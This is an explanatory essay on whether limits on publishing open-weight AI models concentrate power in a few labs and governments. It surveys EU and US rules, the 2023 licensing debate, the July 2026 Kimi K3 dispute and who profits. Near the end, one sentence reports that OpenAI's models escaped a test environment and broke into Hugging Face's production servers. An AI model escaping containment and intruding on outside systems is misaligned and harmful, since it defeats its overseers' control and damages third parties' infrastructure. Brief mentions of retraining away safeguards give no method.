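# Do Limits on Open-Weight AI Release Concentrate Power in Leading Labs and Governments?

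## What are open-weight models, and what limits their release today?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, run and change it. A closed model runs only on computers operated by its developer or a licensed partner, and outsiders can use it only through a website or a paid programming interface. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are open-weight, while the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Since about 2023, governments have debated whether to limit the publication of weights, mostly because they fear that criminals or hostile states will use them. Open-source developers, some economists and civil-liberties groups argue that such limits would leave control of AI to a few companies and the governments that supervise them.

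That answer conflates whether a limit on release makes AI more concentrated with whether the limit is worth having. A limit could prevent enough harm to be justified even if it concentrates the market, and it could be useless even if it doesn't. Both questions depend on what others receive when a developer publishes a model's weights, and on which limits exist. As of December 2026, there are fewer limits than the argument might suggest.

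### What publication hands over

Most current models are neural networks. The network takes in text as a list of numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of fragments of text to improve these predictions. Most of the value of training is in the finished weights, which are just a file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model is harder than storing it. Some open-weight models need specialized hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), while others run on a personal device.

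A customer of a closed service sends text to the provider's model and gets text back. The provider can log, filter or refuse the exchange, replace the model, raise the price or close the account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines without anyone else seeing the data, keep the same version for years, sell access to it, and fine-tune it (train it further on their own material) for a small fraction of the original training cost. Some closed providers also sell fine-tuning, but only on their own servers and under their own rules.

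The rental company Airbnb, for example, told congressional investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba, which develops Qwen, cannot turn those copies off. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of the models summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them.

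Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards by retraining it to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the computing cost of doing this to the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, at a few thousand dollars.

Nobody can recall published weights. A developer can delete the file from its own page to stop new downloads there, but copies on other servers and private disks keep working without needing to contact the developer. The developer can't force a correction onto those copies either. People also modify copies and release them under other names. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic relations with China, counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face,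 the main site for sharing models.

Still, release is permanent only for the weights already published. A developer that published its previous model may keep the next one private, and an old model loses much of its value as newer ones surpass it. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024 but wrote a year later that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. A market that relies on open weights therefore depends on developers continuing to publish new models.

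People often call these models "open source", which overstates how much developers release. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for open-source software licenses, adopted a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few prominent releases qualify, because developers rarely disclose that much about their data. Nobel and colleagues would drop the division between open and closed models. They split an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, source code, weights and human labor, and argue that each can be open to a different degree.

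The difference between open weights and open source has a practical bearing on the argument about concentration. Weights let a holder use and alter a model, but building its successor also takes data, staff and a great deal of computing power. A company in Airbnb's position does not need the developer's service, but it still depends on what the developer decides to publish next.

### The kinds of release limit

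A release limit is any rule, official pressure or penalty that stops, delays or discourages the publication or use of open weights. These limits differ mainly in whom they bind. A license requirement binds the developer before publication, while a procurement bar binds the people who would have bought or used the model and does not restrict publication.

American law can stop American companies from publishing weights, but it cannot easily stop Chinese companies from doing so in China. Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Washington can still restrict the hosting, purchase and use of those models in the United States, or restrict inputs such as chips. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights,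 but only at the right chokepoints.

| Kind of limit | What it does | Who has to comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Makes it illegal to develop, publish or use certain models | Developers; in some versions hosts and users | A bill in the US Congress; press reports of a possible ban on Chinese open models |
| Licensing | Forbids development or release until an authority permits it | Developers | No general regime in the US or the EU |
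| Mandatory pre-release testing | Obliges the developer to test the model, or submit it for testing, before release | Developers | EU evaluation duties for the largest models; voluntary review in the US |
| Developer liability | Makes the developer pay for certain harms from the model | Developers, sometimes distributors | Ordinary negligence law; new EU product rules from December 9, 2026 |
| Export control | Requires a license to send specified items abroad | Exporters | Covers advanced chips; no general US control on published weights |
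| Procurement bar | Forbids public bodies, or their contractors, to buy or use a model | Agencies and contractors | In force for DeepSeek in US federal civilian agencies |
| Official warning | Advises against a model or its maker | Nobody, though cautious companies may obey | A US advisory in September 2026 |
| Company's own decision to withhold | Keeps the weights private | Nobody outside the company | Normal practice for the strongest American models |

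The last row describes a company's own choice, with no authority involved. The table includes it because it affects would-be users in the same way and is easy to mistake for the effect of a law.

A legal duty that looks modest can in effect ban open-weight release. Nobel and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety certifications and imposed continuing obligations for the most powerful models. They argue that open-weight developers could never have met these requirements, since nobody can enforce safeguards on, patch or police copies that strangers hold. This is probably somewhat too strong, because the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The bill would still have required reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, including misuse of altered versions,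 and this would have burdened developers who publish weights far more than those who keep them private. Whether that amounted to a ban would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonable".

A licensing regime in the United States would also face a constitutional problem, because courts are very suspicious of rules that require speakers to get official permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway.

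### Three senses of concentration

People who warn that release limits "concentrate power" may mean market share, control over the rules of use, or state authority over release.

Economists define concentration by market share and usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and has a maximum of 10,000, for a monopoly. In a hypothetical market where four closed providers hold 25 percent each, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If twenty small companies, all running open-weight models, each won 1 percent, evenly at the expense of the four, the index would fall to 4 × 20² + 20 × 1², or 1,620. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so this market would no longer be in that category.

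But if all twenty run the same developer's model, counting by developer gives five firms with 20 percent each and an index of 2,000. Counting the companies that compete to run the model is more useful to a buyer worried about prices, while counting developers is more useful to someone worried about where models come from. Both counts miss a good deal of use, because sales figures do not capture downloads. Airbnb, for example, pays Alibaba nothing, and the House committees acknowledged that spending is a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models.

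Control over the rules of use is the power to decide which requests a model refuses, which customers can use it, and in which countries it is available. The provider of a closed model has this power over all its users, whatever its market share. An open-weight developer can write conditions into a license, but must enforce them in court against users it may not be able to find.

State authority over release is the power of officials to decide whether a model can be released. It can grow without any change in the market. If a government began requiring approval for each release and then approved every application, market concentration, as measured by the HHI, would not change, but officials would have a new veto. When a company voluntarily stops publishing its weights, it gains control over how its models are used, but the state gains no authority over release.

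### How US policy came to its present position

In October 2023, an executive order from the Biden administration directed the Commerce Department to study whether the government should restrict the release of model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. Nobel and colleagues call it the most thorough policy document on the subject, but complain that it dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights and neglected the other components.

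The NTIA's test was marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, and advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. People who cite the recommendation today as settling the case for openness leave out that advice, and the recommendation was based on the models of 2024. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models outright.

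In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it did not cover published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Rules that bind someone now

The European Union has written the most extensive rules. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source license, and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public, is exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the other two.

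The exemption applies only to models released under a free license. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that allow only non-commercial use or that require users above a certain size to seek separate terms. According to the House committees, new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separately. Models under those licenses would therefore lose the exemption under the Commission's guidelines, even though anyone can download them.

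The exemption also excludes models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of weights in use at any moment times the number of text fragments in training. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of the same year, uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. A strong model can thus remain exempt if its developer uses little enough computation to train it, although the Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

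Above the threshold, developers must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They do not need a license or other permission to release a model, and the Act does not forbid publishing the weights. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the Act gave the Commission the power to impose them from August 2, 2026. These rules impose a real cost on developers of very large open models and may deter some releases.

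From December 9, 2026, revised EU rules treat software as a product and hold its maker liable for defects. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a company that gives weights away to win cloud customers, and no court has yet had to decide.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. They must publish a report on each new model at or before its release and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The duties are the same for open and closed models, and a developer that meets them can release a model's weights on the same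 day as its report.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but the amended law does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have become a serious obstacle to releasing open weights. The amended law instead requires disclosure, as California's law does, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

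The US measure that most directly affects an open-weight developer is a procurement ban. On October 20, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security announced that federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The order is based on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security and has an original release date of July 24, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but it excludes national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

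The clause on third-party products could extend the order's effect beyond the agencies it names. A software company that sells to both the government and private customers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek everywhere than to maintain two versions. It is not yet known whether companies have done so.

American export controls are also a limit, but they mostly cover hardware. In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted sales of US AI chips to third-party data centers in arms-embargoed countries and required licenses for five more (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chip restrictions can slow the training of new open-weight models abroad, but they don't affect weights already in circulation. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models applied to a closed developer.

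### The voluntary American framework

Federal review of AI models before release is voluntary in the United States. An executive order of June 2, 2026 authorized the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a channel for developers to submit them for government review before release (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). With the order, the administration changed direction, having begun by dismantling its predecessor's AI rules.

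According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework that followed in August lets companies submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms and does not restrict open models "once they've been released." The White House does not plan to publish the text, so the public knows its terms only through reporting. The quoted phrase covers models that are already out, but it is less clear how the framework treats an American developer who is still deciding whether to publish.

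Companies can still feel pressure to join a voluntary scheme. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and a firm that hopes for federal contracts may not feel free to decline. But any such pressure falls on closed developers. The framework currently puts a small burden on them and none on their open-weight competitors, the opposite of what critics of release limits fear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it feared Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the arrangement could give Chinese open-model companies a boost that the administration probably did not intend.

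### Proposals and reported plans

All stricter limits are either proposals or plans reported in the press. The most sweeping is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. According to the magazine Reason in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Because the bill targets capability, it would stop both closed and open models.

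By contrast, another bill that Congress advanced in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicizing risks is an official warning, the mildest entry in the table, and promotion is not a limit.

The executive branch has considered many limits on open-weight models but adopted few. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was weighing a ban on Chinese open models, while a draft order for a public-private body to supervise model releases had stalled. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* notes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies had already signed a joint letter against a ban on open weights. Axios lists other ideas officials have discussed.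 One would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department also weighed restrictions under supply-chain powers and use of the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations to which Americans may not send controlled goods without a license.

The US came closest to acting through the Entity List. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had still not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

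It is unclear how much a listing would achieve. Axios describes it as effectively cutting off American access, but Zhipu is already listed and anyone can still download its newest model. The House committees report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, called that model the most capable at cyber tasks of any open-weight release yet. A listing restricts what Americans send to a company, not the weights they download from it. It might deter American firms from doing business with the developer, but Airbnb's arrangement shows that they can use a model without doing so.

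### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, made the fullest official case against Chinese open weights. Their staff had spent seven months on it. They used documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor, as well as classified briefings and a September advisory from three federal security agencies.

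The chairmen found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes at that price and performance. They attribute much of the Chinese progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and they see the free distribution of Chinese models as a state strategy to create dependence. They compare it to the spread of Huawei and ZTE network equipment through small American carriers, which continued until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove the equipment.

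The companies provide concrete evidence of how much they use Chinese models, but weaker evidence that they depend on them. Prokerala reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each in computing and operating costs. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model that sits inside a larger system would take six months, which is inconvenient and expensive but much less than the years it took to remove Huawei's hardware. The committees also accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going to China. The committees picked the three companies themselves, so this evidence can't establish how typical such use is.

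*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the report's 12 recommendations. They include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, an inventory of the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency acts on them. If the ban became law, it would reach much further than the DeepSeek order because it would cover contractors and every Chinese developer.

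The effect on concentration would depend heavily on timing. A ban that took effect before comparable American open models were available would push the affected companies toward closed services. If those models came first, the ban might mostly shift business from one set of open models to another.

The Chinese government may also limit releases. It is moving toward a tiered system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use, according to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. The House chairmen likewise mention reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. None of this is settled law, but since most of the capable open weights come from Chinese companies, Chinese restrictions could cut the world's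 supply of new ones more sharply than any measure now before Congress short of a general ban.

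## Who says that limits on release entrench a few firms, and why?

The claim that release limits entrench a few firms predates most of these measures. It took shape in 2023 as an objection to licensing. On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities," enforce safety standards and revoke licenses where necessary. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar appeal soon afterwards, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

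OpenAI, which had the best-known model, wanted the government to require anyone building a comparable one to get permission, and its largest investor agreed. OpenAI proposed to exempt less powerful models by setting a threshold on training computation, which would have spared most start-ups and universities. But a developer who wanted to compete with OpenAI's best model would, almost by definition, have exceeded that threshold.

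Altman had changed his tone by May 2025, when he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," according to Fortune (2025). The objection lasted longer than his proposal because opponents of other rules adopted it.

### The first replies

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered in June 2023 with *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They thought a license requirement would be impossible to enforce, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Their example was Falcon, then one of the best open models, which its developer had trained on 384 Nvidia processors for 60 days. They put the cost below $1 million, though the hourly rental prices they cite imply between $0.8 million and $2.3 million before bulk discounts. They argued that even a rule limited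 to the most powerful models would work only if every capable developer complied voluntarily or governments took on extraordinary powers, and that it would still gain a few years at most.

They also thought licensing would make the market more concentrated, because only a handful of companies could then build the best models. A few companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, already stood to take most of the profit from AI. Prices were a small part of their worry. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single security flaw exposes them all, and a job applicant rejected by one hiring tool may be rejected by every employer that uses it. The few developers would also decide what speech is acceptable for everyone who talks to their chatbots. This kind of concentration is control over the rules of use, and it could be severe even if prices were low.

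Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, went further a month later in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, incapable of harm. A regulator who insists on a safe model must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so they improve faster than anyone outside. A license requirement adds a legal barrier, since newcomers need permission before they can try to match the best existing model. Howard calls licensing "a potent centralization force" and says the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

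Both of these early texts argue that limits would entrench a few firms and that people could evade them, but these complaints are in tension. If anyone can train a strong model out of the regulator's sight, license holders don't have a protected market. Howard even suggests that volunteers could train large models by pooling their gaming computers over the internet, which is hard to reconcile with the warning that a few companies will dominate society. Both complaints could be right if companies with customers and investors obeyed the rule while criminal groups and foreign governments did not. The legal market would then be concentrated, and much of the danger would remain. This prediction is coherent, but it holds only if law-abiding buyers can't download a foreign model, which is why the later dispute over Chinese weights matters so much to the argument.

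In the autumn of 2023, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gathered a much larger group around a milder version. The 1,821 signatories of its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* warn that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition. They also say they disagree about how developers should release open models. The signatories include Narayanan and people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Access Now, all of which campaign for civil liberties online. They also include people from Meta, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had money at stake. We can infer little from a statement that so many could sign about which rules they would oppose. Soon afterwards, Mozilla's president, Surman, was more specific in *A Third Way on AI*,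 where he repeated Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that licensing would increase concentration.

### Who makes the claim now

Open-source organizations have made this claim against a series of measures. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) opposed the California bill, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, arguing that it would speed up AI's existing consolidation in a few large companies. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* (July 2026) gives the most concrete version of the claim, because it identifies who would pay and to whom. It argues that start-ups would bear most of the cost of restrictions on Chinese models. They now build their products on cheap open models, and without those they would have to buy from a handful of closed services, at prices set by the companies the Initiative accuses of seeking the restrictions.

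Civil-liberties groups have taken weaker positions. In March 2024, during the debate around the Commerce Department's study of open weights, CDT joined Mozilla and others in a letter that urged "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models, according to Mozilla (2024). That position allows for some limits. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, signed the 2023 statement, but it is too vague for her signature to amount to a position on market structure. These groups are more used to arguing about free speech and state control of publication, which raise separate questions.

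Scholars who generally favor markets over regulation reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics thinks the one clear beneficiary of a ban on open models would be a small group of American firms with "a legally protected moat." Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, adds that such protection invites companies to spend money on keeping it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights.

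*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), from the more centrist Brookings Institution, argues that a market dominated by a few closed providers would risk regulatory capture, in which the industry steers regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. The captured rules would then keep newcomers out. Howard, by contrast, expected capture to result from licensing. Both could be right, in which case a small initial advantage might keep growing.

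Ben Brooks, former head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, explains in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) how a rule that never mentions open weights can still suppress them. He notes that licensing, export controls and liability all assume a developer controls its model after release. An open developer gives up that control but may still be held responsible for what strangers do with the model. Exemptions for small models help, but they end near the frontier, and a developer that crosses the threshold must meet all the requirements at once. Brooks calls the likely result "digital feudalism," in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of companies.

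Some of Brooks's best evidence concerns choices that companies made without any law requiring them. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years, two days before releasing the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta delayed its largest open model and cited safety concerns as a reason to keep future models private. Both companies were moving toward keeping their frontier models closed and releasing only weaker ones openly. Brooks also concedes that frontier models may cost so much that only a few firms can build them, and that firms willing to give them away may do so only temporarily.

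He accepts some regulation. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing. He would reserve restrictions for cases with strong evidence of harm. In 2025 he judged that the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages. That judgment looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's production servers through unpatched software flaws.

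### The claim as a chain of premises

These writers emphasize different things, and none of them sets out the full argument. It needs five premises:

1. Release limits burden developers who publish weights more than developers who keep them private.
2. Developers therefore publish fewer open-weight models, or weaker ones.
3. Users who would have run those models come to depend on a few closed suppliers.
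4. The suppliers gain control over prices and permitted uses, and the state gains control over release.
5. No other force, such as rivalry among the closed suppliers or open models from abroad, makes up for the loss.

Brooks mostly argues that the burden is unequal, the Open Source Initiative that users become dependent, and Howard that this dependence leads to control. The conclusion also requires that nothing offsets the loss, but hardly anyone defends that assumption. If open models disappeared, strong competition among several closed labs might still keep prices down, though those labs would still decide what their models refuse to do.

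Some limits can skip steps in the chain. A ban on Chinese models would take existing models away from American users even if it placed no burden on American open developers. A company can also reduce the supply of open models by choosing to keep its next model private, without any rule requiring it. So evidence that a ban would raise concentration doesn't show that a testing requirement would, and regulation isn't necessarily the cause when open releases fall.

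### The dispute of July 2026

The argument moved from policy papers to the front pages after Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the model's weights on July 27. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Overall, Stout reports, even skeptics rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026, which would put it a few months behind. Within days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Publishing the weights would let other companies with spare capacity run the model.

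David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, responded on July 17. He said that Washington was hampering American developers while China caught up, and he blamed "bureaucratic controls" promoted in part by "companies seeking regulatory capture." The statement Axios printed named no company, but it came five weeks after Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Such a power would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, but a rule that applies to everyone can still hurt some firms far more than others. The charge therefore depends on how the rule would work in practice, which Sacks did not discuss.

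In the same week, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. He said a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism," with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. On this view, openness, rather than limits on release, gives control to the government. Stout replies that private companies have long supplied free software such as Linux and made their money elsewhere, such as by selling cloud services. This shows that a free product need not become a state product. But Linux grew from many small contributions, while a frontier model needs an enormous sum before anyone can use it, so the comparison only partly answers Ball's argument about investment.

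Ball also expected the administration to create diffuse "regulatory risk" around Chinese models by issuing official warnings. Ball called this a prediction, not a proposal, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI was asking for such warnings. Stout objects that the tactic would protect American firms without the government having to prove unfair pricing or injury. Ball's prediction was at least partly right, because three federal security agencies issued an advisory on Chinese AI companies in September.

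On July 20 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was considering limits on American access to open models, particularly Chinese ones. The measures under discussion included trade blacklists, security warnings and an executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that he expected K3's release to drive a boom in entrepreneurship and give anyone able to run the model their own "sovereign intelligence," but also to bring unknown dangers.

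Officials then shifted their complaint from safety to theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on July 21, and the next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that some people in the industry doubted this because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. Sanctions for distillation would in principle punish developers for how they trained a model, not for publishing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios) reports that advocates of open models feared the sanctions would in practice also deter people from using independently developed models.

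On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories say that open weights create competition among model developers and in cloud services, chips and applications, which keeps the gains from AI from collecting "in a few hands." They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, since each would be a single point of failure. They ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions," give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and treat distillation as legitimate unless someone uses it unlawfully.

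None of the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). The absence of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic quickly drew news coverage. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By August 2 the letter had 235 corporate signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

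Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models are a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He thought banning American businesses from using them would fail as a safety measure, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. He also said the ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied ever having had that goal.

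Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, citing biological weapons as his main example. Instead of a ban, he wanted tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

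Park (2026) reports in *Kimi K3's Open Weights Are Live* that Moonshot published K3's weights the same day. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a personal computer, so most users will still depend on a company to run it, though they can choose which one.

In the title of his July 29 response, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good." This is unfair to Amodei's stated position, but it points to a gap in his reply. A developer can lose the ability to release a strong open model even if open models aren't banned. Amodei wrote that chip controls would hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law, and many of those have open weights. He also says distillation lets Chinese developers come within months of the American frontier. If chip controls and limits on distillation both worked, fewer strong open models would reach the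 market, and closed suppliers would face less competition from them.

Brooks and Amodei both accept evaluation before release, but Brooks would make developers document their release decision, while Anthropic's earlier proposal would let the government block a model that fails. This difference matters more to open developers than whether a policy is called a "ban", because they may have no way to pass a test that requires safeguards to keep working after other people have the model.

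### Who stands to gain

Almost every party to the July dispute had money at stake.

| Party | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed a ban and did not sign the letter; wanted testing, chip controls and action on distillation | Sells only closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones |
| OpenAI | Warned about distillation; signed late | Sells mainly closed models but has published open ones |
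| Google | Signed late | Sells closed models, cloud computing and its own AI chips; owns part of Anthropic |
| Nvidia and AMD | Signed | Sell chips to companies that run open models |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out servers for open and closed models; own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic respectively |
| Meta, Mistral and Reflection | Signed | Publish open-weight models |
| DoorDash | Signed | Uses Chinese open models to cut costs |
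| Mozilla | Signed | Backs open AI start-ups |
| David Sacks | Opposed approval before release | Invests in AI |

The chipmakers' interest is less obvious than the labs'. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so if a few giant companies ran all the models, Nvidia's largest customers could partly replace it. Open models also run in smaller clouds and in companies' own server rooms, and Tom's Hardware points out that those buyers have no chips of their own to use instead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in early 2026 that open models produced a quarter of all tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The letter also asks for more computing power for start-ups, which would help Nvidia too.

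Mozilla is a nonprofit, but it is backing open AI start-ups from reserves of about $1.4 billion, according to Miciano's *Mozilla bets on an open-source counterweight in the global AI race*. Four of the six companies that Kapoor and Narayanan named in 2023 as likely to profit from a concentrated market (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia) signed a letter in 2026 warning against concentration. They may have changed their minds, but a company can also favor competition in one market while dominating a related one. Cheap, plentiful models increase demand for chips and cloud servers, so power could spread among model developers while becoming more concentrated among their suppliers.

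None of this shows whether the claim is true. Nvidia would profit from open models whether or not they spread power, and a ban would benefit Anthropic even if open models weren't dangerous. An argument from public facts, such as Brooks's point about custody, can be judged without considering who makes it. Interests matter more where the public has to take someone's word. Anthropic can see in its own records how much a rival has extracted from its models, and outsiders mostly can't, so its account of distillation needs independent checking, as does Huang's figure for open models.

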